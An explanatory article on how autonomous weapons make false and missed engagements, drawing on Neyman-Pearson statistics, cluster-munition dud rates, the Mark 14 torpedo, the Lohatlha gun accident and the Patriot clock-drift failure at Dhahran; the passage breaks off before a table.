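# Type I and type II errors in autonomous weapons: how software causes them and why their consequences are hard to predict

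## What the two kinds of error mean for a weapon that selects its own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are simple, such as land mines, and others are complex, such as loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect something to strike. A weapon makes a type I error, or false engagement, when it treats a non-target as a target. This error can kill civilians or friendly troops. A weapon makes a type II error, or missed engagement, when it fails to treat a real target as one. This error can let a missile through to the people the weapon protects.

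Predicting a weapon's errors involves two separate questions: how often it will err on average, and on which occasion it will err, against whom and how badly. The common claim that software goes wrong less predictably than fuses and rocket motors do doesn't distinguish between them. In the 1930s, statisticians developed precise terms for average error rates. These terms apply fairly well to weapons but are much less useful for predicting individual errors.

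### Which weapons count as autonomous

Autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, but two existing definitions are similar enough to use here. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), applies the term to weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To engage a target is to apply force to it. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has nearly the same wording, but specifies intervention "by an operator". It explicitly includes weapons whose operator watches and can call off an attack, provided the weapon can attack without further input.

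The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the American directive does not apply to them. Neither definition depends on how advanced the machine is, and the ICRC says an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it already met the American definition.

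The American scheme classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether an operator selects its targets. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can find, track and attack targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision, according to Just Security. The ICRC also excludes computer tools that only advise a person from its definition of autonomous weapons. If a crew fires because a computer has wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the weapon has not acted autonomously. The false identification can arise in the same way as in an autonomous weapon, but the crew had a chance to catch it.

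An autonomous weapon selects a target by comparing what its sensors record with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that its makers have built or trained it to attack. The ICRC's examples are the shape, the heat or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, calls such profiles a technical necessity for any system that independently identifies and strikes targets. The person who activates the weapon chooses a kind of object and perhaps an area, but whatever matches the profile there will trigger the strike, so that person will probably not know in advance which object it will be, or exactly when and where. For this reason, the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* describes all autonomous systems as unpredictable to a degree. This is true even of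 a weapon that works perfectly, and of a mine with no software, and errors add to the unpredictability.

### Errors of the first and second kind

The names for the errors come from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they considered how to accept or reject a hypothesis based on observations. Statisticians now call the hypothesis being tested the null hypothesis, and it stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Rejecting it when it is true is an error of the first kind, and accepting it when it is false is an error of the second kind. Neyman and Pearson compared this to a court's problem, since a court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one.

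For a weapon the natural null hypothesis is "this object is not a lawful target". Attacking the object amounts to rejecting the hypothesis, and holding fire amounts to accepting it. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | The object is not a lawful target | The object is a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks | Type I error (false engagement) | Correct engagement |
| The weapon holds fire | Correct restraint | Type II error (missed engagement) |

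This choice of null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on the attacker, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution. Similarly, according to the ICRC, people are presumed to be civilians in cases of doubt under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and so objects that normally serve civilian purposes are also presumed to be civilian.

The mathematics does not require this choice, however. Designers could instead start from the null hypothesis "this object is a lawful target" and write software that looks for evidence of protection, such as a red cross on a roof. If the software overlooks the cross and the weapon destroys a hospital, the attack is a type II error, because the software accepted a false null hypothesis. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) takes this approach for weapons whose software checks whether an object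 is protected. It calls an attack on a protected object a "protection failure" and needless restraint "false protection". A type I error rate therefore means little without knowing which null hypothesis the software tests. Under the null hypothesis in the table above, a type I error is always a false engagement.

People make these errors too. The research organisation CNA (2018) reported that misidentification led to about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. So false engagements are not in themselves an argument against autonomous weapons. The important questions are how many occur, what causes them and whether anyone can predict them.

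### The threshold and what it trades

An anti-vehicle mine may be designed to explode under any load above a set weight. If its makers set the weight low, the mine will explode under a farmer's car as well as a light military vehicle. If they set it high, both will pass safely. A loaded bus can weigh as much as some armoured vehicles, so no setting removes both errors.

Target-recognition software commonly uses the same kind of cut-off. It scores how closely each object matches the target profile, and the weapon attacks when the score exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false engagements and fewer missed targets, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, designers need better information, from a sharper sensor or a better program.

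Neyman and Pearson observed that the first kind of error is easy to control by itself. A tester who demands strong enough evidence can make the risk as small as he or she likes, and a weapon that never fires will never make a false engagement. (The Department of Defense takes care to exclude this solution. Its directive asks designers to minimise failures "while meeting mission objectives", and not by "never engaging targets".) The hard part is to limit false engagements without missing too many real targets, and for this Neyman and Pearson proved a general result. Let x be a sensor reading, p₁(x) the probability of that reading if the object is a target, and p₀(x) its probability if the object is not. The best rule is to attack when

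p₁(x) / p₀(x) ≥ c

where the designers choose the number c to give the rate of false engagements that they are prepared to accept. No other rule with that rate of false engagements misses fewer targets. The proof assumes that the designers know both probabilities. They may know quite well how a given tank looks to a given sensor. It is much harder to know how everything else in a war zone looks.

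An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms. A group of attack drones searches an area that holds 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks and 990 are other objects such as cars, tractors and sheds. The drones carry enough munitions to attack everything their software selects. The detection rate is the share of tanks that the software correctly classifies as tanks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it misclassifies as tanks.

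| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Tanks attacked, on average | 9.5 | 8 |
| Tanks missed, on average | 0.5 | 2 |
| Other objects attacked, on average | about 20 | about 2 |
| Share of attacks that fall on tanks | 32% | 80% |

With the stricter threshold, the weapon attacks one and a half fewer tanks and about 18 fewer other objects. Most people would accept that trade-off if the other objects were family cars, but they might not if the objects were empty sheds and the tanks were about to overrun a town.

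Requiring the operator and the machine to agree shifts the balance in the same direction. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes a scheme in which the weapon fires only if both perceive the object as unprotected. Suppose that each wrongly clears a protected object one time in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will then wrongly clear it one time in a hundred. But if each also mistakes one real target in ten for a protected object, the weapon will hold fire on 19 real targets out of 100. The operator may also be looking at the object through the machine's own sensors, in which case their mistakes may be related and both may wrongly clear a protected object more than one time in a hundred.

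Neyman and Pearson also allowed for remaining in doubt. A weapon with a working radio link can pass doubtful objects to its operator and wait for an answer. A drone that has lost its link, or a defensive gun with a few seconds to stop a missile, must either attack or hold fire without an answer.

### What the base rate does to the result

At the looser threshold in the example, about two out of three attacks are on something other than a tank, even though the software correctly classifies 95% of tanks and 98% of other objects. This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the weapon examines, is only 1%. Out of 10,000 objects, the weapon would attack 95 of the 100 tanks and 198 of the 9,900 other objects.

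If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of attacks that fall on real targets = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

With the same software and threshold, if 500 of the 1,000 objects in an area were tanks, the weapon would attack 475 tanks and 10 other objects, so 98% of its attacks would be correct. If only one of the 1,000 were a tank, the weapon would have a 95% chance of attacking it but would also attack about 20 other objects, so on average fewer than 5% of its attacks would be correct. At the looser threshold, wrong attacks outnumber correct ones whenever tanks make up less than about 2% of the objects. At the stricter threshold, this happens below about 0.25%.

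If half of the objects on a test range are tanks, the test results are a poor guide to the proportion of attacks that will be wrongful in countryside where almost none of the objects are tanks. That proportion can also rise during a campaign without any change to the weapon, if the enemy withdraws its tanks while civilian traffic remains.

The false-alarm rate is itself less solid than it looks, because it averages over a mixture. Suppose that the 990 other objects are 60 tractors, which the software mistakes for tanks 30% of the time, and 930 cars, which it mistakes 0.2% of the time. That makes 18 tractors and about 2 cars, or 2% overall, exactly as in the example. In a farming district where 200 of the 990 objects are tractors, the same software would attack about 60 tractors, and the overall false-alarm rate would be about 6%. Anyone who knew the tractor problem and could count the tractors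 could forecast this. Someone who knew only the 2% figure could not. (Engineers call a difference between the conditions a trained system learned from and those it meets in use distribution shift.)

Neyman and Pearson offered a "rule of behaviour" that keeps a person from being wrong too often in the long run, but they wrote that it "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case" the hypothesis is true. They also held that when errors of the first kind are unavoidable, only their frequency matters, not which samples they fall on. That is reasonable for a statistician sorting samples, but for a weapon it plainly matters whether a false engagement hits an empty tractor or a full bus, and both count equally in a false-alarm rate.

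### Why the costs differ by role

Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Neyman and Pearson left this judgement to the user of the test, with the remark that a court would want to know whether the punishment was death or a fine. The arithmetic, once someone has supplied the costs, is simple. If a false engagement does harm F and a missed engagement does harm M, the weapon does least harm on average by attacking only when the probability that the object is a real target exceeds F / (F + M). If the harms are equal, it should attack at anything above even odds. If a missed engagement is nine times as bad, it should attack at anything above 10%, and if a false engagement is 99 times as bad, it should hold fire unless it is 99% sure. (This works only if the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right, a property that engineers call calibration.)

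In the tank example, the weapon makes about 18 fewer false engagements with the stricter threshold but misses 1.5 more tanks. The stricter threshold is better unless a missed tank does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false engagement.

The harm of a miss can easily be that large for an air-defence battery. If it fails to engage an incoming missile, the people it protects may be dead within seconds, and nobody can repeat the attempt. Its designers therefore have good reason to choose a low threshold and accept some false engagements. When an attack drone passes over a tank without recognising it, the owner usually loses only the drone and can send another, so a high threshold does little harm.

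These tendencies have exceptions. The tank that the drone missed may go on to kill people. An air-defence battery may mistakenly shoot down a friendly aircraft with its crew aboard. The base rate makes this much more likely when the airspace contains many friendly aircraft and few missiles. A threshold that suits the battery during a missile barrage may therefore be unsuitable an hour later, once the barrage has ended.

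The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as, roughly, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Its directive has no matching term for the opposite error, in which the weapon fails to engage a target it should have engaged. That may suit a policy whose stated aim is to limit unintended engagements, but the missed target is the error that matters most to the people an air-defence battery protects.

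### What the scheme leaves out

The table of four outcomes assumes that each object either is or is not a lawful target and that the weapon hits what it selects. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor picks up the right information, whether the software and the fuse work reliably, and whether the strike lands where it should. Error rates for target recognition cover the sensor and software, but not whether the profile fits the legal definition or whether the strike lands where it should.

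A weapon may correctly recognise a person or object that it would be unlawful to attack. Soldiers who are surrendering or unconscious are still soldiers, but attacking them is unlawful. The ICRC observes that a soldier putting down a weapon and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire, and that a person's status can change within seconds. Tanks and warships are military by nature, but a truck or a hotel becomes a lawful target only while an army uses it in a way that contributes to the fighting. Software may recognise fuel tanks without fail, but it cannot tell from their shape whether the fuel is for an armoured brigade or a village.

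If the null hypothesis is "this object is not a lawful target", then attacking the village's fuel tank is a type I error. A trial that scored the software on recognising fuel tanks would count the same attack as a success. Measured false-alarm rates will therefore tend to understate the rate of legal error when an object's appearance does not show whether it is a lawful target. The gap is probably small for a weapon that detects the signature of a particular military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It could be very large for a weapon that targets ordinary trucks because enemy soldiers drive them, since fleeing civilians drive them too.

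A weapon may select the right target and still hit something else because its guidance fails in the last seconds, or its blast may kill people beside the target. Neither event is a type I error, because the selection was correct. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so a count of unintended engagements would not equal a count of type I errors.

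### Faults, failures and the software behind them

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the design, code or data, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that the fault produces when conditions trigger it. A fault can have no effect for years until the weapon runs for longer than usual or meets an aircraft on an unusual course, so a clean test record does not prove that a program has no faults. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of intended function or inability to perform as intended or designed, and its list of possible causes includes human error, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

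A weapon can also make a false engagement when its program has no fault. The software in the tank example meets its specification and still attacks about 20 objects that are not tanks, because some tractors resemble tanks in its sensor data and the designers accepted a 2% false-alarm rate. Testers can estimate how often these errors happen by counting them, as long as the test resembles the battlefield. An error caused by a fault may never appear in testing and then occur every time the triggering condition arises. Much of the disagreement about whether software errors are predictable arises because some people are thinking of the first kind of error and others of the second.

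Software causes false and missed engagements in four main ways:

- Arithmetic: a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and a tiny discrepancy can build up until the weapon looks for its target in the wrong patch of sky.
- Classification rules: programmers sort objects by features such as speed, height and direction, and a harmless object may satisfy the rules for a threat, as happened when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003, a case that Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* discusses.
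- Data exchange between systems: two computers that share what they detect can disagree about which object is which, so that a missile's label ends up on a friendly aircraft.
- Training data: a program that learns from examples may misjudge anything that its examples did not resemble.

Soldiers can guard against a weapon's error more easily if testing has revealed it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two cases. If tests have shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that mistake. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people, and no test included such radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the weapon until the shooting is over.

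## How conventional munitions fail, and how well their failures are forecast

Armies have tested shells and rockets for far longer than software, and they publish failure rates for many of them. The claim that software errors are harder to predict than mechanical ones rests on a comparison with this record. An ordinary shell does not select a target, so it cannot make a type I or type II error. But its failures can have the same results. An enemy may survive, or the shell may kill someone nobody meant to attack.

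### Duds, early explosions, scatter and wear

A dud is a munition that does not explode when it should, and the dud rate is the share of munitions that are duds. A munition can also explode too early, sometimes inside the barrel, and kill the crew that fired it. Even a munition that works perfectly can land in the wrong place, because no two shells fly exactly alike. All of these failures become more likely with time and use, as barrels erode and explosives slowly decompose.

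Armies estimate dud rates by firing samples. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the US Army did this for submunitions, the small explosives that a cluster shell or rocket scatters over an area. Factories make the shells and rockets in batches called lots. A typical lot for the Multiple Launch Rocket System (MLRS) contained about 3,000 rockets and two million submunitions. The Army treats each lot as uniform because it is produced under the same conditions, so it tests only a small sample. It generally rejected an artillery shell lot if more than 5% of the submunitions in the sample failed to explode.

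Testing ten of the Army's 155 mm cluster shells is enough to distinguish a lot with a 3% dud rate from one with a 10% rate, but not a 5% rate from a 6% rate. Each shell held 88 submunitions, so ten shells make a sample of 880. If the lot's true dud rate is 3%, testers will usually find between 16 and 37 duds, below the limit of 44 (5%). If it is 10%, they will find about 88.

For accuracy, the usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land. If the shots scatter equally in all directions and follow the normal distribution, the share that lands within a distance r of the aim point is

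share within r = 1 − 2^(−(r / CEP)²)

With a CEP of 100 metres, about 500 of 1,000 shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, about 940 within 200 metres, and all but about two within 300 metres. An officer can use these figures to decide how close to a village to fire. But the figures hold only if the shots centre on the aim point. If the gunners have entered the wrong coordinates or misjudged the wind, the whole pattern shifts by a distance that the CEP does not measure.

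Armies can forecast how munitions will age by firing samples from stored lots every few years. If the dud rate in the samples climbs from 2% to 3% over a decade, they can estimate when it will pass 5% and withdraw the lot before then. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, calls this kind of reliability the traditional standard for weapons and accepts that tests and field experience give some certainty about it. Wallach argues that the standard no longer suffices for increasingly autonomous machines. One reason is that every bug fix or new feature can change a program's behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal.

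### Independent failures and shared faults

Suppose a battery fires 1,000 shells, and each independently has a 5% chance of being a dud. With n shells and a dud rate p, the average number of duds is np, or 50, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)), or about 7. In roughly 95% of such barrages, between 36 and 64 shells will fail. The chance of 100 or more duds is less than one in a billion. Nobody can tell which shells will fail, but the commander can predict the total quite closely and fire a few extra shells to make up for it.

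Now suppose an army flies 1,000 drones a day, all running the same program. A fault in the program makes every drone misread its sensor in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on 5% of days. The average is again 50 failures a day, but all 1,000 drones fail on five days out of 100 and none fail on the other 95. The standard deviation is 218 failures a day instead of 7.

Engineers call it common-cause failure when many units fail together because they share one fault. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) warns that large numbers of autonomous weapons of one type could fail simultaneously in this way. A single weapon might also keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If the weapon had to wait for a person's approval before each attack, that person would have a chance to stop it.

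Common-cause failure also weakens testing. Testers can get a fair estimate of the dud rate by firing 100 shells in one morning, but they learn no more about the haze fault from flying 100 drones in one morning than from flying one, because all 100 meet the same weather. Even if they repeat the flights on 20 separate days, they have a 36% chance of never encountering the haze.

Most real cases lie somewhere between the shells and the drones. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two units, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Then

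standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For 1,000 shells with a 5% failure rate, a correlation of only 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 7 to 23. Comparing pairs of shells would not reveal so weak a correlation.

The arithmetic is the same whether the fault is in a program or in a piece of metal. Software does make the second pattern, in which many weapons fail together, easier to produce, because every copy of a program is identical and no two fuses are. But mechanical weapons can also share faults, and identical copies of a program need not fail together. If a program mistakes some tractors for tanks, and each drone flies over a different field, the errors will be spread across many days and places, much like duds.

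### Cluster munitions in tests and in the field

A full MLRS launcher load contained 7,728 submunitions. The Army's goal was a dud rate of at most 5%. If each submunition had an independent 5% chance of failing, a load would leave about 386 duds, and rarely more than 40 above or below that. GAO reported that in tests of the lots available for Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, the dud rate ranged from 2% to 23%. At those rates, a load would leave from about 154 to 1,777 duds depending on the lot, a far wider range than chance alone would produce.

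An officer who knew which lots a launcher was firing could have made a much better forecast, because the Army had test results for each lot. Those results still had to be used with care, since the rockets with the 23% rate had been chilled to −25°F before the test and the Army had not retested them near wartime temperatures. The artillery shells, which had to meet the 5% limit, had lower rates, between 2% and 3.3%.

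The rockets' main defect was in the design. Each submunition had a ribbon that was supposed to shake an arming screw loose as the submunition tumbled through the air. After a second or so the submunition began to spin, and the spin could tighten the screw if it was still in place. Testers found that about half of the duds they analysed had a screw that had not fully loosened, and about a fifth had hit the surface at the wrong angle. Every submunition had the same faulty screw, but the shaking differed from one to the next, so the fault caused a steady rate of duds while most submunitions worked.

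Lot tests can still give the wrong failure rate for every lot at once if the battlefield differs from the test range, which is the mechanical counterpart of distribution shift. An MLRS submunition had to strike at an angle of roughly 65 to 90 degrees to explode, and engineers believed that gusts and uneven ground could change the angle. The Army test-fired its artillery lots only at mild temperatures. It also kept no record of how many submunitions failed in Desert Storm, so GAO had to project the wartime rates from the tests.

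Organisations that clear or study unexploded munitions have long disputed such projections. Norwegian People's Aid, which has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries, said in 2025 that it had found a "substantial difference" between failure rates in tests and in combat. It was re-releasing *M85* (2007), its study of submunitions that self-destruct if they fail to explode on impact. During negotiations on the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, many regarded the M85 family as the most reliable available. Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's 2% failure rate for Rockeye cluster bombs surprisingly low, since clearance teams had found a very large number of Rockeye duds in Kuwait after the 1991 war. In notes to a table of the Pentagon's rates, it added that the Pentagon and others had earlier cited higher rates for many of the weapons listed.

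A Pentagon spokesman put the dud rate of the cluster shells that the United States sent to Ukraine below 2.35%, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. But the press report *US sending cluster weapons that often fail to detonate* found that, by the Pentagon's own statements, the shells contained older grenades known to fail at least 14% of the time. Each shell releases 72 grenades, so the lower rate means fewer than two duds per shell and the higher one at least ten.

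This evidence shows that field dud rates exceed test rates more reliably than it shows by how much. Clearance teams can count the duds they find, but to calculate a dud rate they also need to know how many submunitions fell. In 1991 the US Army did not record how many rounds of each type it had fired. The Pentagon set itself a limit of 1% for the years after 2018, but essentially reversed that policy in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. Norwegian People's Aid doubts that any submunition can achieve 1% in combat, and calculates that even this rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in South Lebanon in 2006.

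So a published dud rate may be several times too low. Someone who knew the true field rate could still forecast the number of duds fairly well, because every large attack leaves some, but forecasting whom they will kill would be much harder. US submunitions killed at least 25 American service members during Desert Storm, and the Army attributed 16 of those deaths to improper handling. In one medical company, soldiers collected duds as souvenirs despite repeated warnings, and some exploded, killing two members of the unit and injuring seven.

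### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's submarines entered the war in December 1941 with a torpedo whose entire stock shared three major design defects. ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, explains how testing missed each defect.

The first defect was that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it, so it passed under its targets. Designers had moved the depth control towards the tail, where it did not respond correctly to water pressure, and had made the warhead heavier. The Navy's test instrument also measured depth by pressure and was also in the wrong position, so it had the same error as the control it was checking. Practice warheads were lighter than real ones, which hid the effect of the extra weight. In exercises, crews aimed below the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody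 asked how far below it the torpedoes were going.

In June 1942, submariners in Australia fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a net, and it cut a hole at 25 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance rejected the result, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. It acknowledged the error that August after further tests.

The second defect was in the magnetic exploder, which was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the hull. It often went off too early, by as much as 50 feet. In 1926 the Navy had sunk an old submarine with the first live shot of a torpedo carrying the new exploder, but it never repeated the test before the war. Most of the Navy's other tests took place at about the same magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place.

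The third defect was in the part meant to set off the warhead on impact. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, and a hard impact could jam it. The Naval Undersea Museum notes that direct hits bent the pin while glancing hits worked, so the best shots were the most likely to fail. Engineers had noticed the problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but faster torpedoes soon struck too hard for it.

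| Defect | Official action | Time since the US entered the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ran too deep | August 1942: Bureau announced the 10-foot error | 8 months |
| Exploded too early | July 1943: Pacific Fleet ordered the magnetic feature switched off | 19 months |
| Failed on direct hits | September 1943: Navy corrected the contact exploder | 21 months |

The date of the last correction comes from NavWeaps, which puts the order on the magnetic feature a month earlier, in June. A passage that Zimmerman (2013) quotes also states that isolating all three defects took 21 months.

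The delay was partly because each defect hid the next. While torpedoes ran far beneath their targets, the magnetic exploder seldom went off early. Early explosions became obvious once crews had corrected the depth, and after switching off the magnetic feature, they discovered how often torpedoes hit a ship directly and failed to explode. On 24 July 1943, the day of the fleet's order, the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded.

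The problem was hard to detect from average figures. A mid-1943 report listed only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, or about 0.5%. Such statistics reassured the Bureau, as did the wide differences between crews. Some captains reported hits with over 60% of their shots and others with under 10%, which made human error seem a good explanation. According to the same history, the official reports were inaccurate.

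The Mark 14 is strong evidence that mechanical weapons, like software, can fail all at once rather than independently. The retesting problem Wallach describes for software is not new either, since each increase in the weight of the Mark 14's warhead changed how the torpedo ran. The trouble extended to the Mark 15 torpedo, which surface ships fired, because it used the same exploder, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

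But some shared faults are easy to deal with once someone has found them. After the Bureau announced the depth error, crews set their torpedoes ten feet shallower and got good results. A constant error is more predictable than random scatter. The pin's jamming was harder to diagnose because it depended on the angle of the hit, just as a software fault may depend on the angle of an approaching aircraft.

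### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. The official inquiry found that the failure was mechanical, although discussions of robot weapons have often treated it as a software failure.

South Africa's defence minister, Lekota (2007), described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within set limits. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst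 along the line.

On this account, the crew had chosen the target and aimed by hand, so the gun was not operating as an autonomous weapon. Details of the burst remain uncertain. Lekota described 15 to 20 shots in under a second, which is more than one barrel of this type can fire. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

The software theory appeared within days. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the country's air-defence guns in the 1990s. Young had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and said the manufacturer had reportedly warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. Foreign outlets picked up the story. The Register asked in the subheading of *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) whether a software glitch was to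 blame, and Engadget titled its report *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007). By November most observers had discounted a software cause, according to ITWeb, but that news attracted less attention than the original theory.

In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry, whose technical committee included independent engineers and scientists. Semono (2008, *Lekota*) reported that the connection between the hand-motor selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The investigators found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 such guns. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, and both inquiries ruled out software and human negligence as causes.

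Young did not accept the finding on negligence or that a broken part was a sufficient explanation. He told Engelbrecht that the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning beyond a set arc and would have halted the swing and cut off the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. An opposition party asked a similar question about the gun's fixed safety pins and demanded that the government publish the full report (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha report*). A ministry spokesman had already said that full publication was unlikely (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). The announced finding identifies the part that broke, but not the force that turned a gun its crew had supposedly clamped.

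A wrong command from a computer and a broken link in a gearbox can both make a gun swing round, so witnesses could not have told which had happened. The investigators could examine the sheared pin after the accident and look for the same damage in 47 other guns. A software error may leave no such trace unless the program records what it did. A few days after the accident, the defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman said that if a computer error was responsible, the cause might never be found. Even physical evidence does not always settle a dispute about the cause. When the barrel of a new howitzer exploded during an Indian field trial, army sources blamed the ammunition, but the ammunition's manufacturer replied that more than 1,000 rounds had fired without trouble, NDTV reported.

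The Lohatlha accident was unexpected mainly because the army lacked information. Each of the eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds without incident shortly before the accident, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). If the army had received a report of the earlier failure abroad, it might have inspected its guns and learned that about one in five had a broken pin. It could then have forecast that a gun would eventually come loose, but not that this would happen to the gun at the right-hand end of a line during live firing, or that the gun would swing left, towards the other crews.

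## Dhahran, 1991: a Patriot battery fails to engage a Scud

Unlike the South African army, which never received the report that might have led it to inspect its guns, the US Army received such a report about its Patriot air-defence missile system on 11 February 1991, during the war against Iraq. Two weeks later, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery that should have engaged the Scud did not fire, because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

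The Dhahran failure is probably the clearest documented case of a type II error caused by code. Most of what is known about it comes from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), for which investigators examined the machine instructions that caused the error. Patriot batteries made the opposite error, type I, in Iraq in 2003, when they fired on friendly aircraft.

The Scud arrived at 8:32 pm on 25 February. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* reports that it broke up on re-entry and that its warhead hit a warehouse used as a barracks in the suburb of Al Khobar. About 100 people were injured. Two Patriot batteries were in range, but one was out of operation. The other, Alpha Battery, was running, and its crew expected an attack. *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper by Saǧlam (2016), reports that a unit further forward had tracked the Scud towards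 Dhahran, but that Alpha Battery's operators saw no sign of it. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* reports that their battalion commander, watching a monitor in a bunker, could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking the missile as it came within about 20 miles of the air base.

A Patriot crew can decide when to fire or leave the decision to the computer. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets by itself, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. In either mode, the system needs a track to engage a target. A track is the computer's running record of one detected object, and Alpha Battery had no track of this Scud.

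### How the computer confirmed a target

Patriot's radar first searches with its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will appear next. It then processes only the echoes from a limited zone around that point, called the range gate. If the computer finds an object inside the gate, it confirms the object as a Scud and keeps tracking it the same way. Otherwise, it dismisses the original detection as a false alarm.

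This check guards against type I errors, since a stray echo is unlikely to reappear exactly where a Scud would be. Even so, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriot interceptors fired in the war, or about 71, went after debris or false targets. The same check will also reject a real Scud if the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, causing a type II error.

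### One tenth of a second in binary

The prediction required the time in seconds. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, as a whole number, so the program multiplied the count by one tenth. In decimal notation one tenth is exactly 0.1. In binary it never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal:

0.0001100110011001100110011001100…

The computer dated from the 1970s and its registers, the temporary stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value must have stopped 23 digits after the point. That makes it 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about 0.000000095. The clock time therefore fell behind by 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so

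error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

*The Patriot Missile Failure* puts the cut in the binary value of 0.1 at 24 digits after the point, but GAO's figures match a cut after 23. The extra digit would have reduced the error to about 0.13 seconds. Rounding the last stored digit up, instead of dropping the rest, would have made the actual error a quarter as large.

GAO calculated how far the error moved the range gate. The last column below, which is not in GAO's table, extrapolates from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours, assuming the shift grows in proportion to time.

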